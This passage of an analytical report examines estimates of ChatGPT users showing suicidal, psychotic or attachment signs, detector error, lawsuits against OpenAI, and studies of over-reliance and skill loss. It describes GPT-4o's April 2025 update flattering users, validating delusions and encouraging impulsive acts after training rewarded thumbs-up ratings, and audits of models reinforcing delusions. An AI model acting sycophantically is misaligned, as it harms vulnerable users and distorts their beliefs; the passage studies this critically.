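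A fixed threshold also imposes very different duties on services of similar size. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users. With 4% fewer, it would have been below the threshold. The law also counts each service separately, so a company with two chatbots that each had 40 million users could avoid the heaviest duties, even if together they reached far more than 45 million people.

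### When companies count themselves

The Commission publishes companies' own figures and, according to PPC Land, states that this does not mean it endorses how the companies calculated them. OpenAI has reasons to prefer a high count in its public announcements, but a low count is more convenient under the DSA. A low count can keep a service below the threshold, and designated companies pay a supervisory fee that depends partly on how many users they have. OpenAI can truthfully give advertisers a worldwide count of everyone who sends a message and give the EU a count of people who use search.

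Lorente and Gardhouse argue that all ChatGPT users should count, rather than only those who use search, because any prompt might trigger a search automatically. The choice of definition made little difference by October 2025, when even the narrower count was far above the threshold, but it may have mattered six months earlier. Search had 41.3 million users in the six months to March 2025, so another 3.7 million people who used ChatGPT without searching would have brought the total to 45 million. There were probably more than that, since the search feature was new, so the Commission could have started its assessment half a year sooner under the broader definition.

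Regulators can require a company to explain its calculation and the data behind it. Article 33 of the law, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces, also lets the Commission set a counting method for all companies. That method could specify whether a chatbot that only sometimes searches must report all of its users, and could require a separate count for an assistant inside a larger service.

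## OpenAI's estimate of users in mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, and news outlets multiplied the two numbers. TechBriefly (2025) reported the result as "over one million people each week".

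The rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about changes to ChatGPT's default model. The post gives percentages but not numbers of people. The numbers below assume 800 million users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
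| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Psychosis means losing touch with reality, for instance by hearing voices or having a delusion, which is a false belief that persists despite evidence against it. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy. To identify emotional attachment, OpenAI looks for signs that someone may be attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

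OpenAI found that some users showed more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The number of different users could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

### Why the 2025 rates don't carry over to 1.2 billion users

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users a year later. At the old rates, 840,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and each of the other groups would include 1.8 million. But OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI does not seem to have published new rates for all users since.

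The 400 million users that ChatGPT added may show suicidal signs more or less often than the first 800 million. The total number of users showing these signs would be 1.5 million if the rate among the added users is half that of the original users, and 2.4 million if it is double. Both figures assume that the rate among the original users has not changed.

Changes to the model can also affect the rate. If a new version suggests a helpline as soon as someone sounds low, some people may close the app before they write anything explicit. The measured rate would then fall even if nobody felt better.

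### How OpenAI measured the rates

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, and outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. It then used a system to flag conversations. In its post, OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations the system checked, over what period, or how often it was wrong.

OpenAI explains in a footnote why some errors are unavoidable. A detector has to balance precision, the share of flagged conversations that do show the signs, against recall, the share of all such conversations that it finds. A cautious detector misses many people in trouble, and making it more sensitive causes it to flag harmless conversations too, such as one with a novelist writing a suicidal character's diary. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall.

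False positives matter most when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose that 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce about 800,000 false flags, so 59% of the people it flagged would be unaffected. Dividing all the flagged users by 800 million would give a rate of 0.17%, when the true rate is 0.07%.

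The same reasoning limits how many users OpenAI's system could have wrongly flagged. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users that the system flagged each week, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.07% of users, or about one in 1,400. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected the figure.

For a rare condition, the correction is roughly:

**true rate = (share flagged − share wrongly flagged) ÷ recall**

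In the example, that is 0.17% minus 0.10%, divided by 1, or 0.07%. The result is very sensitive to the assumed rate of false flags. If analysts assumed that the detector wrongly flagged 0.12% of users, their estimate would be 0.05%, or 400,000 people, while an assumed rate of 0.08% would give 0.09%, or 720,000. If the detector caught only half of the real cases, the 0.07% left after subtracting false flags would mean a true rate of 0.14%, or about 1.1 million people.

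Clinicians can estimate precision with fairly little work by reading a sample of flagged conversations. In the example, they would confirm about 410 in every 1,000. Estimating recall takes far more work. If the detector missed as many people as it caught, the 560,000 people it missed would be scattered among nearly 800 million unflagged users. Clinicians would have to read a week of conversations from about 1,400 unflagged users to find one missed case.

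Reviewers might also disagree about which users were in distress. When psychiatrists and psychologists graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people tossing coins would agree half the time. They were grading the quality of replies, but telling a bleak joke from a suicide plan is probably no easier.

Heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake because they have more conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 1 conversation in 10,000, someone who has five conversations a week has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, and someone who has 100 has a chance of about 1%. The heavy user is 20 times as likely to appear distressed even if both are well. A study that used these flags to test whether heavy use harms people would therefore find a link even if heavy use did no harm.

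### Users, messages, weeks and years

OpenAI also published the share of messages that show each kind of sign. In July 2025 the average user sent about 26 messages a week. If that rate still held in October, 800 million users were sending about 20.8 billion messages a week.

| Signs in a message | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 2.1 million |
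| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 10.4 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | 6.2 million |

The user rates are better for estimating how many people may need help, and the message rates for estimating how many difficult replies ChatGPT has to get right. Applying the 0.05% message rate to users would give 400,000 suicidal users, a third of the figure from the user rate.

The two suicide rates also have different definitions. The user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also covers explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them might count towards the message rate but not the user rate. Dividing 10.4 million messages by 1.2 million users therefore doesn't give the number of suicidal messages per person.

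The weekly rates don't give a yearly total, because the same people may be counted in more than one week. If 1.2 million users showed suicidal signs every week, the total number of different users over a year could be from 1.2 million to 62.4 million. OpenAI could narrow this range by reporting how many users flagged in one week are flagged again in later weeks.

### Comparing ChatGPT's users with the general population

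The period matters just as much in comparisons with surveys. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large American government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide at some point in 2023, and 1.4% said they had made a plan. OpenAI's rate of 0.15% is about a ninth of that 1.4%, but it covers one week and the survey covers a year, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually well.

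Without knowing how long people's plans last, we can't convert the survey figure to a weekly rate or tell whether the rate is higher among ChatGPT's users or the general population. If everyone who made a plan had it for one week of the year, the weekly rate in the general population would be 1.4% divided by 52, or 0.027%, and the rate among ChatGPT's users would be more than five times as high. If plans lasted five or six weeks on average, the two rates would be about equal. If they lasted longer, the rate among ChatGPT's users would be lower.

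Even if the periods match, the survey and OpenAI's estimate differ in other ways. The survey covers American adults, whereas ChatGPT has users worldwide, including teenagers. The survey counts people who admit to a suicide plan when asked, while OpenAI can detect only what users type. Many people with suicidal plans presumably never mention them to a chatbot.

Comparisons are even harder for psychosis, because people having a psychotic episode often don't recognise it and may not report it in a survey. Attachment to ChatGPT can't be compared with a rate among people who have never used it, so researchers would have to measure consequences that also happen to non-users, such as losing touch with friends.

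### From signs of distress to harm caused by ChatGPT

To conclude from OpenAI's estimates that ChatGPT harms more than a million people a week, one would normally have to show that:

1. the flagged users really are in distress;
2. distress is more common among ChatGPT's users than among similar people who don't use it;
3. ChatGPT caused the extra distress, or made existing distress worse.

OpenAI's figures are evidence for only the first claim. Even a sound comparison with non-users would not show whether chatbots cause distress, because distressed people may seek them out.

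In a hypothetical town of a million adults, 1,000 are suicidal in a given week. Two in five of them use a chatbot that week, perhaps because they want someone to talk to, while one in five of the other adults do. About 0.2% of the chatbot's users are then suicidal, compared with 0.075% of non-users. The users are 2.7 times as likely to be suicidal, even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone.

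People may also tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Cases like hers would make distress look more common in chat records than in medical ones, even if the amount of distress were the same. The chatbot's effect in such cases is hard to judge, because it may comfort someone who would otherwise have told nobody, or it may replace a conversation with a person who could have stepped in.

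ChatGPT could easily make some people safer and others less safe. Suppose that talking to it makes 2% of the 1.2 million users with suicidal signs safer and 1% less safe. Then 24,000 people are safer and 12,000 are in greater danger, so the excess harm is negative and a comparison of averages would favour ChatGPT. But a better model might have helped those 12,000 people, and a company can't excuse these failures by pointing to the average.

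Researchers have studied emotional dependence by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use one. These experiments are usually far too small to study rarer events. At a weekly rate of 0.15%, only one or two people in a group of 1,000 would show suicidal signs in any given week.

OpenAI has enough users to learn more by giving a new model to a random half of them and comparing how often each half shows signs of distress a month later. The detector's false positives would matter less because they should be about equally common in both groups. However, a model that changed how people talk could still distort the result.

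### Research on chatbots and delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat records of 19 people who say a chatbot harmed them. The researchers recruited them through public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. Some had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers interviewed many of them for a related study, and the interviews matched the chat records.

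The researchers included only participants whose records showed evidence of delusions, so the study can show how such conversations develop but not how often they happen. It also has no comparison group of people who had similar beliefs and talked to a chatbot without getting worse. Some participants might have developed delusions anyway, and their chat records alone can't rule that out.

*DelusionEval* (2026) instead measures chatbot behaviour that may feed delusions. It cites a growing number of clinical reports that link long use of chatbots to psychiatric harm. One suggested mechanism is a feedback loop. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that his neighbours are watching him. If the chatbot treats the idea as plausible, he may return more certain and with more to report. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its users, would make this more likely.

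*DelusionEval* argues that tests should use long conversations like those vulnerable people have, which ordinary chat datasets don't capture well. This criticism of short tests is sensible, since a model may respond well to one strange remark but still go along with a delusion after 300 messages. To estimate how many people are harmed, though, researchers would need to know, in addition to test scores, how many people with delusions use the chatbot and how many of them get worse because of its replies.

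The case that chatbots can worsen some people's delusions is fairly strong, because the mechanism is plausible and the chat records show it in detail. There is much less evidence on how many people this happens to, and OpenAI's figure of 560,000 users doesn't measure that.

### How well ChatGPT responded

OpenAI's post was mainly about improving ChatGPT's replies. It reported three kinds of evidence that the October model handled distress better than earlier ones.

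| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in poor replies in real use | Score on OpenAI's automated test, August model → October model | Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

A reply counts as "poor" here if it doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines. GPT-4o is an older model, and the other two are versions of GPT-5.

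The automated tests show much larger gains than the clinicians' verdicts. On psychosis and mania, for instance, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two comparisons use different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grading is too generous. The clinicians' figures still deserve more weight, because OpenAI designed both the automated test and the behaviour it rewards.

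The reductions in real use are the most relevant figures, but OpenAI doesn't give the failure rates they are based on. If ChatGPT had been mishandling 10% of messages with suicidal signs, a 65% reduction would leave 3.5%, or about 360,000 poor replies a week. If it had been mishandling 1%, about 36,000 would remain. Readers can't infer the actual rate from the test scores, because OpenAI deliberately built the tests around cases that its models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

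Long conversations are a particular concern. OpenAI says its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations that it chose because the models were likely to fail. That is a good result on a hard test, but even one failure in 20 is a lot when someone asks for help ending their life.

A good reply may not be enough if nobody else finds out that a user is in danger. OpenAI has since introduced a feature that lets ChatGPT contact someone the user trusts. However, Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up could be difficult for a person in crisis. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on failures in the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send to teenagers' parents. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use around the same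 time.

### Requests for the underlying data

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's rates, because the conversations are private and the company hasn't published its detector's results in detail. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times in October 2025 that the company should have included rates from earlier months. Without them, outsiders couldn't tell whether the problem was getting better or worse.

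Several American states subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of an investigation into users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The information they obtain may not become public.

OpenAI could answer most of the open questions without releasing anyone's conversations. The most useful figures would be the detector's precision and recall, the weekly rates over a year or more, the share of flagged users who are flagged again, and the rates by age, country and amount of use. Precision and recall should come first, since the other figures depend on them.

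### Where the lawsuits stand

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they make seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Megan Garcia had already sued Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI over another death (Fortune, 2025).

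The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but didn't end them. If so, better detection alone would not have saved him.

OpenAI denies responsibility, and told the court that a full reading of the chat history showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

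Both points matter, but neither settles the case. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but a user with such thoughts is also the kind a chatbot could push closer to suicide. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not have been the only cause. A chatbot that suggests a helpline 100 times can also say something dangerous in its other messages.

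On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune reports that the suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. According to Fortune, a suit filed in December was the first to link a chatbot to a homicide and the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to name Microsoft. It concerned a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge has since refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit brought for the man's estate.

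In February 2026, the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from different California courts so that one judge could handle the issues they share. Each family still has its own claim. The order initially covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

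By 1 December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In a statement from Tech Justice Law (2026), his family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI could not use its argument from the Raine case about earlier risk factors. The same lawyers filed two other suits for people who survived what they describe as psychosis caused by ChatGPT.

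According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, it was still unclear in early December whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove that the company was negligent.

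States have begun to sue OpenAI as well. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

The number of lawsuits is no better than OpenAI's percentages as a measure of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. A family can sue only if it discovers the conversations, suspects that they mattered and finds a lawyer, so 33 cases could be a small fraction of the total. Some of the 33 may fail because ChatGPT made no difference. A trial could establish what happened to one person in far more detail than any detector can, but a verdict for the Raines would not show how many of the other 1.2 million users a week were in similar danger.

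## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and reliance on chatbots

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful statements. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew there was a problem. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

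ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. If each sent 20 messages a week, a figure between the averages for mid-2024 and mid-2025, they would have sent about 4.3 billion in the three days between the end of the rollout and the start of the rollback, though some went to other models. OpenAI has not published how often the new version dangerously encouraged someone, but at a hypothetical rate of 1 reply in 100,000, it would have done so about 43,000 times.

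### How users' ratings changed the model

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things like whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

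A small change in the weights given to reward signals can change which reply scores higher overall. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and two signals each score a candid reply and a flattering one out of ten.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 30% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

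Raising the weight on ratings from 30% to 40% switches training from favouring candour to favouring flattery, even though both signals still give each reply the same scores. The real system uses many more signals, and OpenAI hasn't published their weights.

Ratings were probably only one cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

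### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those measures because of the same habit that made it a problem.

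OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so they would not have covered a chatbot persuading an ordinary user to quit a job.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

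This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check it against the training records. It is still fairly credible because it includes the embarrassing detail that staff had raised concerns before the launch.

### A fault that everyone shares

People normally protect themselves from bad advice by asking someone else. If three friends are each wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong only one time in 1,000. If all three repeat what the same chatbot told them, and the chatbot is also wrong one time in ten, they will all be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement will make the advice look more reliable than it is.

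Sycophancy interferes with this kind of checking in a different way, because the model gives people the answers they seem to want. After a quarrel, a husband and wife might each ask ChatGPT who was being unreasonable, and each might get the answer that the other was. They could discover the problem by comparing their chats, but people who have just been told they are right may not want to.

A shared fault is also easier to fix. OpenAI restored the old model for everyone in about a day, whereas a thousand counsellors who had picked up the habit of flattering their clients would need retraining one at a time. The rollback doesn't undo anything users did in the meantime, such as sending an angry letter or stopping a medicine, but it does stop further harm from the same cause.

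The company could act quickly because the change was sudden and obvious. Slower changes are harder to notice. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or becoming attached to it, began to increase almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method, applied to the old posts, could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the flattering update.

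Forum posts are a rough guide to behaviour. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. People also post about what they find new or upsetting, so attachment may have become more interesting to discuss as well as more common. Still, the timing suggests that restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o removed only the most obvious part of the problem.

A later audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It used a separate language model to play a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or grand scientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour, which included flattery, reinforcing delusions and intensifying emotions. GPT-5 was still often sycophantic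 and rarely pushed back.

The audit also found that results can depend on how researchers reach a model. Most use the API, which lets software send requests to the model directly. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. When the researchers retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed completely. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and connection, and agreement between the graders was moderate. But anyone who multiplies a failure rate from an API test by ChatGPT's user count is applying it to people who use the chat window, and the rate may be out of date within weeks.

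### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

An audit with simulated users can't measure how often real people rely too much on a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups, is the largest attempt to measure something close to this. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025.

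The researchers define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have these effects. A first filter removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a language model then rated each remaining one from "none" to "severe".

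| What the model looked for | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or presents invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | the user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | the user's identity is bound up with Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
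| Reliance and dependency | the user says they can't function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |

The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases of the first three were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The researchers treat attachment and reliance as conditions that make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself.

None of these categories matches over-reliance exactly. The study leaves out most loss of skill, on the grounds that someone who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. The reliance category is the closest match, but it depends on what people type. It will probably include someone who writes that they can't get through the day without Claude, but it will miss someone who accepts every wrong answer about their taxes without comment.

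The ratings are also less exact than they look in the table. The researchers found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe is an error of one level. About 1 conversation in 245 had moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If the model wrongly rated a tenth of these as severe, those errors would make up about half of all the cases it labelled severe. The model could also have rated some severe cases too low, and the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

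In fewer cases, the researchers found signs that the harm had happened. Some users acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed, for instance by ending a relationship. Others sent a message Claude had drafted and later told Claude they regretted it. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret sending a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

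### How users rated these conversations

Claude also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, across all three types. The share fell below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them.

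This independently supports OpenAI's explanation of the April update. A company that rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings in these conversations rewards it for confirming delusions and making people's decisions for them. The users who rate responses may not be typical, but a company would train on their ratings.

The effect isn't inevitable. Anthropic also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, which it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. This suggests that ordinary training would not remove the problem.

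### Why a rate per conversation isn't a number of people

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rates in their study, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The study examined each conversation separately and didn't track users, so we can't tell how many people those 76,000 conversations would involve.

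Suppose that 100,000 people have ten conversations each in a week, and 1 in 1,000 of the resulting million conversations is severe. That makes 1,000 severe conversations. If they are scattered at random, they involve nearly 1,000 people, or about 1% of users. If they all come from people whose every conversation is severe, they involve only 100 people, or 0.1% of users, even though the rate per conversation is the same. The people in this second group are probably in much more trouble than those in the first.

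The total number of conversations also depends on whether users continue old conversations or start new ones. Someone who starts a new conversation about the same obsession every morning for a month adds 30 to the total, but would add only one by continuing a single conversation.

To convert the rate from conversations to accounts, Anthropic would have to link the two and report the share of accounts that had at least one severe conversation in a week. Outsiders would also need a user count to turn that share into a number of people, and Anthropic had not published one for Claude by October 2026.

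The rates may also not apply to ChatGPT, because people use it differently. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where the potential for disempowerment was close to zero. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential. Nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work, so the rate for ChatGPT could well be higher, even if the two models behaved identically.

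### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A study of conversations can't show whether the chatbot made anyone more dependent, but an experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes closer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

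In the trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, from one minute a day to almost 28, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or people whose month was going badly used ChatGPT more.

Random assignment does allow comparisons between versions of the chatbot and between kinds of conversation, and the differences were small. People who used a voice version finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. That is around a twentieth of the usual difference between people, which is about 0.8 points. Voice users also finished 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent on the chatbot, on a five-point scale. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than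 open-ended ones did.

Even these comparisons could be biased, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot. People used the expressive voice version for about six minutes a day and the text version for about four, so the adjustment compares a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user. If keen users were lonelier to begin with in ways the first questionnaire missed, the adjustment would make voice look better than it is. Comparing the groups without it would preserve the benefit of random assignment.

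The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Across all the groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the holidays or the season could explain both changes. On this evidence, the excess harm could be positive, negative or zero.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations. It found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, and that signs of dependence were concentrated among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth. These findings are a good reason to look for problems among heavy users first, but they don't show that cutting their use would help them. A future trial could test this by randomly asking some people to use a chatbot for five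 minutes a day and others for thirty.

### Skills after the chatbot is gone

Experiments on skills have produced clearer results, because researchers can take the chatbot away and see what people can do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, and another group worked without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

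| | With chatbot earlier | Without chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: problems solved | 57% | 74% |
| First experiment: problems skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment: problems solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment: problems skipped | 10% | 7% |

The researchers point out a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. This removed more weak participants from the group without a chatbot, which made that group look better. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took beforehand without help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

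The six-point gap is the better estimate, and it is still notable after a session of about 15 minutes. The other group had just done 11 problems by hand, so the gap may come from practice that the chatbot's users missed rather than from damage to their abilities. Missing that practice harms a student who needs to learn fractions, but it may not matter for an accountant who will always have a calculator.

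Within the chatbot group, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who didn't use the chatbot. These differences don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful, because participants chose how to use the chatbot, and people who enjoy fractions may be less inclined to ask for the answer. The groups did about equally well on the test beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely, but three easy problems can't measure motivation well.

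Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They varied the cost of asking an AI for help, and lowering it led participants to ask more often. Participants who chose to ask did worse than the others once the help was gone, but the help may not be the reason, since people who struggle with puzzles have more reason to ask.

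*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, tested people on a workplace-style problem, some with an AI assistant, and then questioned all of them without it. Unlike Liu and colleagues, it found no detectable harm from earlier use of the assistant, and having had it slightly helped less educated participants. The results probably differ because the follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, while Liu and colleagues tested people on new problems. Someone can remember what an assistant explained about one problem without becoming any better at solving the next.

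None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show a lasting loss of skill. Their results also can't be used directly in the formula for people affected, because they are differences in average scores, not shares of people harmed. If the average score of 100 people on three problems fell by six percentage points, 18 people might each have solved one problem fewer, or six people who would have solved all three might have solved none. A researcher would first have to decide how large a loss counts as harm, and then report how many people lost at least that much.

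### What 0.1% of users means

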